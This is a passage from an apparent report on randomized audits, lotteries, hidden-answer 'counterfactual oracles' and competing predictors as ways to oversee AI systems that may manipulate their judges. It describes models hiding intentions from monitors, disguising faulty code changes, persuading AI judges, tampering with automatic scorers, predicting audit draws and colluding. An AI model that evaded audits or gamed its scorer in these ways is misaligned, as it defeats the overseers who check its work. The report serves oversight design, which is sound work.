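Still, the number of passing answers is a better sign than most. No single answer controls how many others pass. When all of them pass, cheats can escape notice, but training also stops reinforcing them because none scores above average, although the model does not unlearn them.

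Judges of a research plan usually have to rely on signs of weakness in the text, such as an exaggerated claim, a missing comparison or numbers that contradict each other. A model can rewrite the plan to remove all of these without improving the idea, and training may even teach it to do so. Li and colleagues cite earlier research in which training against a monitor that read a model's reasoning taught the model to hide its intentions.

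Some signs of a faulty proposal are harder for its writer to change, such as an independent system failing to reproduce a result, or failures on tests written by someone else. Engineers can also target code changes that affect critical systems, because a reassuring description cannot alter which systems a change affects. A fault in these changes would do more harm, even if they are no more likely than others to be faulty.

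### Dividing the audits

Checkers can direct most of their checks at suspicious outputs and choose the rest at random. Li and colleagues tested a related design in the number task. The chance of an audit fell as more answers in a group passed, but it never dropped below 10%, and the corrections were larger for groups that were less likely to be audited. Cheating ended at 0.3%. The model solved 6.8 percentage points more new puzzles than the one trained with equal audit chances. It solved 1.2 points fewer than the one trained with pure targeting, a difference that could be due to chance. This was a single run, and the researchers had set the audit chances using 5,250 additional checked answers that they did not count in the budget. Still, the result suggests that keeping every group at some risk of an audit need not reduce performance much.

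The company with 200 code changes and 20 audits shows why it helps to choose some audits at random. Suppose its engineers flag 40 changes as suspicious. At first, eight of the ten bad changes are among them. Later the model learns to make bad changes look ordinary, and all ten are among the 160 unflagged changes. The table gives the average number of bad changes found in each case, assuming every audit of a bad change detects the problem.

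| Division of the 20 audits | Found while the signs work | Found after the signs disappear | Audit chance for an unflagged change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 flagged | 4 | 0 | 0% |
| 15 flagged, 5 random unflagged | 3.1 | 0.3 | 3% |
| 10 flagged, 10 random unflagged | 2.1 | 0.6 | 6% |
| 20 random from all 200 | 1 | 1 | 10% |

If the company cared only about how many bad changes it found in this batch, it would have no reason to divide its audits between random and targeted ones. Targeting every audit would be best unless the engineers thought there was more than a 75% chance that the signs had disappeared. But they would have no good way to judge that chance, since targeted audits might find nothing because the model had become honest or because it had learned to hide its faults.

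Random audits of unflagged changes can help tell these apart and let the company estimate how many faults it is missing. Five random audits per batch have a 28% chance of finding at least one of the ten hidden bad changes in a batch, and about an 80% chance over five batches. A company that could not tolerate five batches of hidden faults would need to make a larger share of its audits random.

The company can also set the share based on incentives. With the payoffs and 80% detection rate from the earlier inspection game, auditing 25% of changes is enough to deter bad ones. The company reaches that rate for the 40 flagged changes by auditing ten of them. More targeted audits would catch more faults but are not needed for deterrence, so the company can use the other ten audits on unflagged changes.

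Under the even division, an unflagged bad change has a 6.25% chance of an audit and on average keeps 75% of its value to the model. The audits deter such a change only if removing the warning signs leaves the model worse off by at least that much, for example because the disguised change no longer does what the model wanted. Braverman and Garg's condition for lotteries has the same form. The difference in audit rates between suspicious and ordinary-looking work can be no larger than the model's loss from making suspicious work look ordinary.

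When a persuasive model can remove the signs that get a change flagged with almost no effort, the company has to audit flagged and unflagged changes at nearly equal rates, which means choosing almost all the audits at random. It would then need more audits or larger penalties to deter bad changes at all. It could instead keep dividing audits evenly between random and targeted checks and raise the penalty for faults in unflagged changes from 4 to 19 times the gain from an undetected one, but Li and colleagues' results suggest that rare, large corrections could make the model worse at its work.

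The best split between random and targeted audits will therefore change as the model does. A small random share is reasonable while targeted audits find several times as many faults per check, as OSHA's and Gujarat's inspectors might. If random audits begin to find faults just as often, the warning signs used to choose targets have stopped helping, and the company should rely on random audits until it has better signs.

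## Using a random sample to find out whether selection has been gamed

Comparing random checks with targeted ones also helps when there are more proposals than a research group can check. If the group verifies only its judges' favorites and most of them fail, the problems may be hard or the judges may be choosing badly. The group cannot tell which, because it never tests the proposals the judges turned down.

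People learn the outcome only for the cases that somebody selected, which Lakkaraju and colleagues named the *selective labels problem* in 2017. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D’Amour (2025) describes advising a company that wanted to use software to improve its decisions on small loans. When a loan officer had approved an applicant whom the software would have refused, repayment records showed which decision was right. But there were no such records for applicants whom the officer had refused and the software would have approved, because they had received no loan. Similar applicants who did get loans were an unreliable guide, since officers may have acted on impressions they never wrote down.

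If judges keep rejecting sound but plainly written research proposals, they never see one succeed. Filling a few slots by random draw lets them see how some of the proposals they would have rejected turn out.

### Comparing ranked and random proposals

Suppose the group with 200 proposals and 20 slots per round gives 15 slots to the top-ranked proposals and fills the other five at random from the remaining 185. After 20 rounds, it has verified 300 top-ranked proposals and 100 random ones. If 60 of the top-ranked proposals (20%) and 19 of the random ones (19%) succeed, the judges' scores have not measurably improved selection.

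However, 100 checks leave a wide margin of error. The 95% margin on the random group's success rate is about

1.96 × √(0.19 × 0.81 / 100) = 0.077,

or 8 percentage points either way. The ranked group's rate is also uncertain, so the margin on the difference between the groups is about 9 points. The top-ranked proposals could really be 10 points better than the rest, or 8 points worse.

Smaller differences take far more checks to detect. The table shows how many random checks give an 80% chance of detecting a given difference, assuming that 20% of ranked proposals succeed and that the group keeps verifying three ranked proposals for every random one.

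| True success rate of the other proposals | Random checks needed | Rounds needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 110 | 23 |
| 15% | 570 | 114 |
| 18% | 3,900 | 790 |
| 19% | 16,300 | 3,250 |

The group rarely needs to detect a small difference, because good judges should produce a large one. Suppose 40% of the 90 acceptable proposals in the running example succeed and all the others fail. Judges who recognized the manipulation would fill the ranked slots with acceptable proposals, and 40% of those would succeed, compared with 16% of the random ones. If the manipulation works, manipulative proposals take ten of the 15 ranked slots, and only 13% of ranked proposals succeed, compared with 18% of random ones. After 20 rounds, that 5-point gap could be chance, but it would be clear that the ranked proposals lacked the 24-point advantage expected from good judges.

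If the selected proposals do no better than a random sample, that doesn't prove manipulation, since honest proposals can also be hard to rank. Manipulation becomes a more likely explanation if selection's advantage disappears after developers train a model on the judges' ratings, or disappears for AI proposals but not for human ones.

Scores can also pass this test easily. The US Internal Revenue Service examines about 15,000 randomly selected tax returns a year to measure underpayment, and separately audits returns that look risky. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) used the random audits from 2006 to 2014 to simulate different ways of choosing 600 returns a year. Choosing those with the highest predicted underpayment would have recovered $43.6 million in total, compared with $12.7 million for random choice. It would also have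 reduced the share of audits that found less than $200 from 53.1% to 36.5%.

But the targeted audits were a poor sample of taxpayers as a whole. A model trained mostly on the returns it had selected was off by 16.4% in estimating the average underpayment. Making about a tenth of the audits random reduced the error to 6.1%, while the amount recovered fell only to $41.3 million, a drop that could be due to chance. The IRS trains its risk score on the random audits, not the targeted ones. A laboratory that wants a model to predict which proposals will succeed has the same reason to keep some random checks.

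### Weighting by selection probability

A group can't measure the overall quality of its proposals by averaging the results of all its checks. Suppose 120 of the 300 proposals chosen by rank succeed, and 10 of the 100 chosen at random do. The raw success rate is 130 out of 400, or 32.5%, but three-quarters of the checks went to a small, favored minority of the proposals.

*Inverse-probability weighting* corrects for this by counting each verified proposal as one divided by its selection probability. The estimated success rate is

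(1/N) · Σ y_i / p_i,

where *N* is the number of proposals submitted, y_i is 1 if proposal *i* succeeded and 0 if it failed, p_i is its selection probability, and the sum covers the verified proposals. The ranked proposals were certain to get a slot, so each counts once. The random ones had a chance of 5/185, so each counts 37 times. With 4,000 proposals over 20 rounds, the estimate is (120 + 10 × 37)/4,000, or about 12%.

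This works because a proposal with a one-in-37 chance of selection appears in one draw out of 37 and then counts 37 times, so on average it counts once. The judges' scores don't have to be accurate, but the group has to know the selection probabilities.

Every proposal also needs some chance of selection, because weighting the results can't account for proposals that could never appear among them. Thresholds exclude some proposals entirely, and the Clipped Linear Lottery that Goldberg and colleagues proposed can do the same to the lowest-scoring ones. If the group excludes 100 of its 200 proposals, the success rate of those 100 could be anything from 0% to 100%. The overall success rate could then fall anywhere in a 50-point range, even if the group verifies all the others.

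*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that human decisions rarely meet this condition, because people reject seemingly obvious cases every time. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains exact estimates only by assuming that every kind of case has some chance of selection and that the choice does not depend on unrecorded information. A group that runs its own draw can make both assumptions true by giving every proposal, even one it would otherwise reject, a small chance of selection.

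But the estimate becomes unstable when selection probabilities are very small, because a single lucky success at a probability of 1% counts as 100. Henderson and colleagues tested a rule that gave tax returns a higher chance of audit the larger their predicted underpayment, and then weighted the results. The rule recovered $41.5 million, and its estimates were off by only 0.4% on average, but individual estimates varied about twice as much as those from a fully random sample. Settings that recovered $1 million less reduced this variation by about a fifth.

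Unreliable scores can still make the sample more efficient. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) grouped AI models' answers by the models' stated confidence, checked random answers in each group, and weighted the groups by size. Many of the models were overconfident, but that did not bias the results, because the confidence levels only determined the groups. GPT-5.5 answered 80.5% of one benchmark's questions correctly. With 200 checks divided in proportion to group size, the estimate of that figure was typically off by 2.5 percentage points, compared with about 2.8 for a simple random sample of 200. Dividing the checks equally among the groups increased the error to 4.6 points, because some groups contained very few answers.

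A research group could sort proposals by the judges' scores in the same way, even if it suspected manipulation. If the scores were worthless, proportional sampling would still do about as well as a simple random draw.

### Estimating what another rule would have chosen

Selection probabilities can also help people estimate how well a rule they never used would have worked. Some computer science conferences cap the chance that any reviewer gets a particular paper, to stop reviewers from arranging to review their friends' work. Saveski, Jecmen and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies*, used this randomness to evaluate other ways of assigning reviewers. They studied a workshop with 95 papers and the AAAI conference with 8,450, and weighted each review by

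(chance of this pairing under the other policy) / (chance under the policy actually used).

The workshop had given equal weight to reviewers' interest in a paper and to its similarity to their own work. Saveski and colleagues estimated that giving similarity a weight between 75% and 90% would have assigned papers to reviewers with significantly more expertise. Above 90%, the estimates became much less certain because too many of the new pairings could not have occurred in the original assignment. Saveski and colleagues also estimated that randomizing the assignment had reduced reviewers' expertise only slightly.

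The AAAI estimates needed further assumptions, such as that a reviewer who matches a paper at least as well on every recorded measure has at least as much expertise. Only about 76% of the comparable pairs in the AAAI data fit that assumption. Reviewers also rated their own expertise, and those ratings are weak evidence of whether their reviews were right.

A laboratory could use this method to test a new judge on past proposals. Suppose the new judge's 15 favorites in each round are all among the 185 proposals that the old judges ranked lower. Five random draws from those 185 would include only about 0.4 of the favorites per round on average, so 20 rounds would provide about eight outcomes. A partial lottery that gave more proposals a substantial chance of selection would make the comparison more precise.

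### Reviewing what nobody flagged

Selective labels are also a problem for outputs that go unchecked. If people review only the outputs that an AI auditor flags, they never see the errors it misses. Agarwal and colleagues suggest a hidden random review, in which a judge also examines a random share ρ of the unflagged answers. The results can be used to estimate how many errors the auditor misses.

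Suppose an AI system gives 1,000 answers and the auditor flags 100, of which 80 are wrong. With ρ = 5%, the judge also reviews about 45 of the 900 unflagged answers. If three of those are wrong, each represents 20, so the estimated total is 80 + 3 × 20 = 140 wrong answers. Without the random review, people would know of only 80. An estimate based on three errors is imprecise, however, and the number of missed errors could plausibly be anywhere from about a dozen to more than 160.

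The random review would still find errors even if the auditor almost stopped flagging answers, as one did in Agarwal and colleagues' experiments. If 60% of 1,000 unflagged answers were wrong, reviewing a random 5% of them would find about 30 errors.

Agarwal and colleagues warn against recording unreviewed answers as correct in later training data. Doing so would teach a model that its undetected errors were good answers.

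### What a clean sample rules out

A random sample with no faults does not show that there are none. If a share *p* of outputs is faulty, the chance that *n* random checks find no fault is (1 − p)ⁿ. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* sets this chance to 5% to get a 95% upper limit on the fault rate:

1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For 100 checks, the limit is 2.95%. With more than about 30 checks, the limit is close to 3/*n*, an approximation known as the *rule of three*. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes the rule's use for side effects that never appeared in a drug's trials.

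A company that finds no fault in 100 randomly chosen code changes could therefore still have a fault rate of about 3%. To bring that upper limit down to one in 1,000, it would need 3,000 checks without a fault. If one output in 10,000 is disastrous, 100 random checks miss it 99% of the time.

These limits also assume that a check always catches a fault when there is one. When a study reports no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for it. If checks catch only half of the faults, the limit after 100 clean checks doubles to about 6%. If some kind of manipulated output can pass every check, a clean sample gives no protection against it.

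### Fooled checks and old estimates

The comparison between ranked and random proposals has the same weakness. If a person or an AI model verifies a proposal just by reading it again, the persuasive writing that won it a high score may also win it a favorable verdict. Ranked proposals would then seem to succeed more often, and the group would wrongly conclude that its judges were choosing well. Persuasive writing has less influence on experiments and replications, especially if the people who assess the results do not know how a proposal was selected.

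Choi and colleagues give a correction for an AI judge that makes mistakes. If it accepts a share *s* of correct answers and a share *a* of wrong ones, and accepts a share *q* overall, the true share of correct answers is

(q − a) / (s − a).

For example, if a judge with *s* = 0.9 and *a* = 0.4 accepts 70% of answers, then the estimate is that 60% are correct. But people have to measure *s* and *a* by checking some answers themselves, and persuasion can change both. Suppose a model learns to get 60% of its wrong answers accepted instead of 40%, while the share of its answers that are correct stays the same. The judge then accepts 78% of answers, and someone still using the old *a* would estimate that 76% are correct, when the true share is still 60%.

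Even without manipulation, AI judges seldom saved human effort in these tests. Measuring a judge's error rates took fewer human checks than measuring another model's accuracy directly in only 6 of 56 pairings of judge and model, and in none on a second benchmark that included images. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but using it would have taken about four times as many human checks as measuring GPT-5.5's accuracy directly. Most of GPT-5.5's answers were right, so a judge could look accurate while accepting many of the wrong ones.

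Estimates also go out of date when a model changes. If developers replace the model after round 15, the results from the first 15 rounds describe proposals from the old one. The last five rounds contain only 25 random checks, with a margin of about 15 percentage points. For a while after each change, a group could draw ten proposals at random instead of five, which would reduce the margin to about 11 points after five rounds.

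## Randomizing who judges and whether anyone reads the answer

Besides determining which outputs people examine, a random draw can determine who examines them, or whether anyone reads an AI system's answer at all. Authors who don't know who their judge will be cannot pick an easy one or write for a particular person. If nobody reads the answers that determine a model's reward, the model can't increase its reward by persuading readers.

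### Capping a reviewer's chance of getting a paper

Large computer science conferences assign thousands of papers at once and let reviewers bid for the ones they want to review. A reviewer can use a bid to get a friend's paper and praise it, or a rival's paper and reject it. In *Mitigating Manipulation in Peer Review via Randomized Reviewer Assignments*, Jecmen, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proposed limiting how often such a bid can succeed.

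Conferences usually give each pair of reviewer *r* and paper *p* a similarity score, S_rp, based on the reviewer's past work and bids. They then choose the assignment with the highest total similarity, which a reviewer who knows the method can exploit. Jecmen and colleagues replace each yes-or-no assignment with a probability, F_rp, and find the probabilities that

maximize Σ S_rp·F_rp, with every F_rp ≤ Q.

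*Q* is the cap on each probability. Each paper's probabilities must also add up to the number of reviews it needs, and each reviewer's probabilities must add up to no more than the number of papers they can handle. With a cap of 50%, a paper that needs three reviews must have at least six possible reviewers. Standard software solves this kind of problem quickly.

The conference then has to turn the probabilities into an assignment. If two reviewers each take one of two papers and every pairing has a 50% chance, a coin toss can choose between the two possible assignments. In larger cases, the algorithm finds a loop of reviewers and papers whose pairings are still undecided. It raises the probability of every other pairing in the loop and lowers the rest until one reaches 0 or 1. It chooses at random which set to raise, with odds that keep each pairing's overall chance the same, and repeats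 the process until every pairing is decided.

Randomizing assignments matches reviewers to papers less well. On data from the 2018 ICLR conference, with 911 papers and 2,435 reviewers, capping each reviewer's chance of getting any given paper at 50% kept 90.8% of the highest possible similarity. Jecmen and colleagues also simulated a reviewer who bid for one target paper and against all the others. Under the usual method, the reviewer with the eighth-best match to the paper never got it without bidding and always got it with a dishonest bid. Even the hundredth-best match succeeded more than a quarter of the time. The cap limited every reviewer's chance to 50%, but it slightly raised the chances of some poorly matched reviewers because more people could now get each paper.

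Capping each reviewer's chance of being assigned a paper does not stop two colluding reviewers from landing on the same one, where they could outvote an honest third. Capping the chance that arbitrary pairs are assigned together is computationally intractable in general, but a conference can efficiently keep members of the same institution apart. In the ICLR data, keeping members of random 15-reviewer groups apart did not reduce similarity any further.

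### What conferences gained from randomizing

*Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer Review Assignment Strategies in Computer Science*, by Saveski, Jecmen and colleagues, reports that a 2021 workshop and the 2022 AAAI conference capped the chance of assigning any reviewer to a given paper at 50% and 52%, respectively. NeurIPS randomized less when it first tried this in 2024. Its assignment kept 98% of the usual match quality, according to Xu, Fang and colleagues (2024), but a colluding reviewer could still have up to a 90% chance of getting the paper they wanted.

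NeurIPS also spread the chances among good reviewers, using a method from *A One-Size-Fits-All Approach to Improving Randomness in Paper Assignment* (2023). In the sum above, it replaced each probability *x* with *x* − 0.1*x*², so that each increase in a reviewer's chance adds less to the total. Suppose two reviewers compete for one place, the weaker match has 90% of the other's similarity, and workloads are ignored. A 90% cap alone would give them chances of 90% and 10%, while adding the spreading method gives them 74% and 26%.

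In *A Unified Framework for Scalable and Robust Paper Assignment*, Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested whether such methods break up arrangements in which two people bid for and receive each other's papers. They simulated a conference with 20,000 papers and 22,000 reviewers, and used a 90% cap for every random method.

| Method | Match quality | Mutual arrangements |
|---|---|---|
| Usual method | 100% | 86 |
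| Cap | 99.9% | 86 |
| Cap and spreading | 98.0% | 117 |
| Cap, spreading and explicit penalties | 97.4% | 1 |

On a smaller dataset that imitates collusion through bids, the counts were 170, 162, 150 and 1. This mild randomness did little, and nearly all the improvement came from penalizing suspicious patterns directly. A tighter cap would help more, because if the two draws were independent, a mutual arrangement could succeed 81% of the time under a 90% cap but 25% of the time under a 50% cap.

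AAAI used the version with penalties in 2026 for 22,495 papers. Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Robustness in Paper–Reviewer Assignment for AAAI 2026* that mutual arrangements fell from 950 to none in the first phase, while the assignment kept 97.2% of the highest possible quality. Many of the 950 were probably innocent, since people in the same field tend to want each other's papers. Bids still strongly influenced assignments, and at least half of the reviewers who made a positive bid received only papers they had bid for.

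Nobody can measure how much dishonest reviewing these methods prevented, because conferences don't know which reviewers were manipulating their assignments. The cap is still a guarantee. A research group whose software matches AI proposals to judges by topic could use it, since a model could otherwise learn to use the vocabulary that sends its work to lenient judges.

### Lots in Venice and in citizens' panels

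Venice used lots for a similar purpose when it elected its head of state, the doge, between 1268 and 1797. Walsh and Xia, in *Venetian Elections and Lot-based Voting Rules*, describe ten rounds. A lot reduced about 1,000 eligible men to 30, and a second lot reduced the 30 to nine. The nine elected a college of 40, each of whom needed seven of the nine votes. Lots and votes then alternated through colleges of 12, 25, 9, 45 and 11, until a final college of 41 elected the doge with at least 25 votes. No lot could draw two members of the same family.

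The first two lots made it hard for a faction to control the process. A faction with a third of the electorate had less than a 1% chance of holding seven of the first nine seats, ignoring the rule about families. The lots also kept anyone from knowing in advance whose votes were worth buying.

Walsh and Xia studied simpler rules that choose some of the votes by lot and then hold an ordinary election. A manipulator looking for a useful false vote has to work out each candidate's chance of winning, which they prove is computationally hard under several voting rules. This is weak protection against an AI system, because the proofs concern the hardest cases and a computer can often estimate the chances well enough by simulating the draw many times. Walsh and Xia also quote critics who called the Venetian procedure "security theatre" but granted that it gave some resistance to corruption.

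Bagg argues in *Sortition as Anti-Corruption* that randomly chosen citizens could help oversee governments today. Powerful interests can influence who becomes an official, tempt officials with future jobs, and benefit from the assumptions that political elites share. Random selection prevents them from influencing who is chosen, and citizens who serve briefly are less exposed to the other two problems.

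But Bagg thinks that citizens chosen by lot should not write laws. Legislation is so open-ended that they would need long training, and the people who trained them and set their agenda could steer them. It is safer to have these citizens answer a narrow yes-or-no question, as a jury does, with a standard fixed in advance and an advocate for each side. For AI proposals, this suggests asking randomly chosen judges whether an experiment has a valid control group, for example, instead of which research program deserves support. It also suggests that a model should not choose the questions or brief the judges on its own work. Bagg's safeguard still depends on advocates of similar ability, and it applies to AI proposals only by analogy.

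A random draw of people can also be manipulated. Organizers of citizens' assemblies usually invite a random sample of the population, ask the volunteers for details such as age and political views, and draw a panel that meets quotas for each group. *Manipulation-Robust Selection of Citizens' Assemblies* (Flanigan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) found that Leximin, a widely used method, is highly manipulable by volunteers who misreport these details.

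Leximin tries to be fair by raising the lowest selection probabilities as far as possible, but it ignores how high the others become. Baharav and Flanigan (2024), in *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition*, explain that a volunteer who guesses which characteristics the quotas need most can claim to have them and become certain of a seat. Minimizing the highest probability instead prevents this, but often leaves many people with no chance at all. Baharav and Flanigan propose choosing the probabilities that minimize

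highest/average + average/lowest.

If the average chance is 10%, the highest 20% and the lowest 5%, this comes to 4. If someone's chance reached 100%, the first term alone would be 10. On data from real assemblies, their method nearly always brought both the highest and lowest chances close to their best possible values. A group that reserves slots for certain kinds of AI proposal would face the same problem if it let models label their own work, because a model could claim whichever category had the fewest entries.

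### Arguments that work on nearly everyone

Choosing judges at random protects well against an author who has a few friendly judges and could otherwise pick them. It also makes it harder to tailor a proposal to one person, if the judges are drawn after the text is final. It protects much less against a general ability to persuade, and AI systems are already more persuasive than expert human persuaders in written conversation.

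Suppose an argument would persuade some share of a large group of judges, and a panel is drawn at random from that group. The table gives the chance that the panel approves.

| Judges the argument would persuade | One judge | Majority of 3 | Majority of 11 | At least 7 of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 3% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 30% | 30% | 22% | 8% | 0.4% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 9% |
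| 70% | 70% | 78% | 92% | 46% |
| 90% | 90% | 97% | over 99.9% | 95% |

An author who could choose the judges would succeed every time, even with an argument that persuades only 10% of people. A random panel almost eliminates that advantage, but once an argument works on most people, a larger panel is more likely to approve it. Under the Venetian requirement of seven votes out of nine, an argument has to persuade a larger share of people before it is likely to pass, but the rule also rejects about a quarter of the sound proposals that 80% of judges would support.

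In the limiting case where every voter ranks the same candidate first, Walsh and Xia prove that choosing the voters by lottery does not change the winner, provided the voting rule always elects a unanimous first choice.

Choosing an AI judge at random has the same limit when the judges share weaknesses, as many of those Hwang and colleagues tested did. A mixed pool helps only if some judges can detect what others miss. Random selection could even make matters worse in training, since it would always reward an argument that fools every judge but seldom one that fools only a single judge.

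Random assignment also helps when a judge may depend on the author, as it did with environmental auditors in Gujarat. This would matter if a developer's favorite reviewers expected more work in return for approval.

### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

If an argument can persuade any reader, the remaining option is to make the model's reward independent of readers. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes a way to do this for an *oracle*, an AI system that can act only by answering questions. The proposed design is called a *counterfactual oracle*.

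1. People ask about something they can measure later, such as a company's profit, and the oracle gives its answer.
2. A random draw that the oracle cannot predict decides whether to hide the answer. The chance of hiding it is small.
3. If the draw hides the answer, nobody ever reads it. An automatic system waits for the true figure, compares it with the answer and gives the oracle its score.
4. If the draw does not hide the answer, the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and only then do people read what it wrote.

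Let *F* be the true figure, *o* the oracle's answer and *E* the event that the draw hides it. The oracle's average reward is

Pr(E) · E[S(F, o) | E],

where the second term is the average score when nobody reads the answer. The score S(F, o) can be −(F − o)², which is highest on average when *o* is the expected value of *F*. An answer that frightens investors or flatters its readers might change what happens in the world, but only in cases that earn the oracle nothing. In the cases that count, its best strategy is to be accurate.

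Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrated this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. When the public saw a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the prediction. If a company would otherwise have made 6, a public prediction of 6 led to a profit of 7.8. An oracle rewarded for accuracy after people had read its answer would do best by predicting 10.5, since

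0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5.

That prediction is self-fulfilling. The counterfactual oracle learned from hidden answers and came to predict profits almost perfectly when nobody saw its predictions. Its public predictions were still wrong, because it was predicting what would have happened if nobody had seen them.

Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, shows that the idea also works for a system that only predicts the next observation, without a separate reward. People ask it to predict what will happen given that its answer stays hidden, and they can compare this with its prediction given that the answer is public. In the example, it would predict 6 if the answer is hidden and 10.5 if it is public, and the difference is a sign that announcing a prediction could change the result.

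### Which questions suit it

The oracle suits questions with precise answers that an automatic system can check without anyone reading the prediction. For example, it can predict whether a treatment will work only if somebody still tests the treatment when the draw hides the prediction. It cannot be scored this way on writing a good research plan, because a plan has no effect to measure unless somebody reads it.

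A research group could still use the oracle to help choose which plans to verify. Suppose the oracle is a model that predicts each proposal's chance of passing verification, and the group has 200 proposals but can verify only 20. The group draws five at random, hides the predictions for those five, and verifies them. It scores the hidden predictions against the results, then uses the other 195 predictions to choose the remaining 15 proposals to verify. The five random proposals would also give the group an unbiased sample for evaluating its selection.

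This arrangement gives the model no reason to exaggerate, because no prediction that anyone reads affects its score. But the model learns slowly, because only 2.5% of its predictions count in each round and the results from the other 15 slots must not affect its reward. Persuasive proposals could still mislead the verifiers.

The score does not cover any explanation the model adds to its prediction. The design removes the reward for persuasive wording but does not remove persuasive habits from earlier training. Restricting the answer to a number leaves less room for those habits.

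Armstrong and O'Rourke's *low-bandwidth oracle* limits the answer further by choosing from a short list of safe options. Its users always see the choice. To score an oracle that recommends research projects, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest funding both its choice and a randomly drawn project, then rewarding the oracle for how much better its choice does. The random project is needed as a baseline because one project's success or failure doesn't show whether the oracle chose better than chance. But unless someone hides which project the oracle recommended, the people judging both will know, and the oracle may benefit if its choice influences their judgment.

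### Objections to the counterfactual oracle

The automatic scorer is the most obvious weak point. If the oracle can alter the scorer, or the source that reports the true figure, it can earn a high reward without being accurate. People cannot catch this by reading the hidden answers, because the design requires that they never see them. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that the scorer is secure. That is plausible for a small program that subtracts one published number from another, but much less so for an AI judge that interprets a long answer. The design moves the problem of manipulation from human readers to a machine, which helps only if the machine is simple enough to protect.

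Hiding answers can also fail when several oracles answer the same question. If the draw hides one oracle's prediction and people then consult a second, the first may have predicted what would happen once people had read the second answer. In the company example, if each oracle assumes that the other's prediction will be public, both can predict 10.5, which is again self-fulfilling. Armstrong and O'Rourke reply that people must not ask another oracle after hiding an answer. One organization could follow that rule, but competing companies would have to hide their answers at the same time, which seems hard to arrange.

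The argument also assumes that the oracle cares only about its reward in the current episode. An oracle that cared about the success of its later versions could use a public answer to get them released or make their questions easier, even if that answer earned no reward. Shutting the oracle down before anyone reads the answer rules out any reward in the current episode, but it does not prove that training has produced a system without longer-term aims. Developers can score each question separately so that training at least does not favor such aims, but they would need other evidence that none have developed.

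The oracle must also be unable to predict the draw, which determines which answers are scored. If it could tell that people would read an answer, it would have no incentive to make that answer accurate, because its reward would not depend on what it said. Even a working draw doesn't directly penalize a harmful answer that people read. It protects them because the oracle must choose one answer before it knows whether that answer will be read or scored.

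### Making predictors compete

Hiding answers wastes some of them, and it does not help people choose among actions whose results depend on what they do. If people ask a model to predict the result of each action and then take the best one, the model might steer them toward an action whose result is easier to predict.

In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson (2025) discusses an example with two actions. The better one leads to a good outcome half the time, and the other a quarter of the time. The model's score is the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the outcome that occurs. If it is honest, people take the better action and it scores −0.69 on average. If it understates the better action's chance of success as 20%, people take the other one, and its average score rises to −0.56.

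Hudson's remedy is to have two models compete, with each one's score equal to its own accuracy minus the other's:

S₁ = s(p₁, outcome) − s(p₂, outcome).

A model now gains nothing by steering people toward a more predictable action, because doing so raises both terms equally. Suppose one model lies as before and the other is honest. If people act on the more favorable prediction for each action, they still take the better action, and the liar loses 0.22 on average for its inaccurate prediction. If people instead choose at random which model to believe, they follow the liar half the time. The liar gains nothing in those cases and loses 0.22 in the rest.

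Hudson proves that honest predictions are an equilibrium under these rules, and that in every equilibrium people take the action they prefer. Hudson also proves that, among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only this kind of zero-sum competition can provide such an incentive, so the incentive is unlikely to arise by accident.

In a simulation with eight actions and eight possible outcomes, models trained without competition became better at predicting whichever action people took but worse at predicting the actions overall, and people's results stopped improving early. With competition, both the predictions and the results kept improving. Competition between two slightly different predictions from the same model also removed manipulation the model had already learned, and did so faster than training in which predictions could no longer affect the choice.

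The theory assumes that all the models have access to the true probabilities, and the experiments used a toy problem. The models must also optimize for the score. Two copies that shared some other goal could deliberately make the same false prediction, and both would still score zero. As with the counterfactual oracle, the scores cover only predictions about measurable outcomes, so they do not ensure that a written argument is honest.

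Competition alone also gives models only a weak incentive to be honest about actions that people never take. Hudson shows that random choice can strengthen this incentive, because a model risks losing points on every action that might be selected. An earlier result needs only one model, provided people are willing to take every action with some probability. Hudson objects that people cannot commit to taking terrible actions at random. This objection is weaker when the action is a safe check on a proposal, because a bad draw wastes only one checking slot.

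## Weak points of a lottery and how to run the draw

A uniform draw ignores how good a proposal looks, but it favors whoever submits the most. Suppose the 200 proposals in the running example come from ten sources with 20 each, and one source adds 200 more. That source now has 220 of the 400 proposals and receives an average of 11 of the 20 slots instead of two. Unless the group has set a threshold, the source can gain these slots without making the extra proposals persuasive.

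### Quotas and draws between sources

The simplest remedy is a quota. The US government's medical research agency found evidence that AI tools had let some researchers submit more than 40 applications in one round (NIH, 2025). It now accepts at most six a year from each lead researcher, with exceptions for training and conference grants. In the running example, a limit of 20 proposals per source would keep the flooding source at two slots.

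Other funders have stopped accepting open applications. The GC Gibson Charitable Trust, a British funder with £16 million, typically made about ten grants through its online process. In 2025 it received more than 600 applications and closed the process early. In 2026 it ended online applications, blaming AI, according to Civil Society's *Funder closes online applications and says AI has ‘ruined the process’* (2026). It now finds recipients through its trustees' networks and a database of earlier applicants. This prevents an unmanageable number of applications, but a new charity that no trustee knows has almost no chance of being considered. Drawing 50 of the 600 applications at random and reading only those would also have limited the work, while giving every applicant a chance.

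AI may not be the main cause of such surges. Moss, in *Is AI really the driving force behind overwhelmed trusts and foundations?*, reports a survey in which 22% of responding foundations called AI-written applications a moderate challenge and 7% a significant concern. People in the sector also blamed rising need and cuts to government grants. One said that many funders had seen applications double or triple, and that AI made them quick to produce. The cause matters because a quota per source doesn't limit a surge of new applicants like the one at the British Academy.

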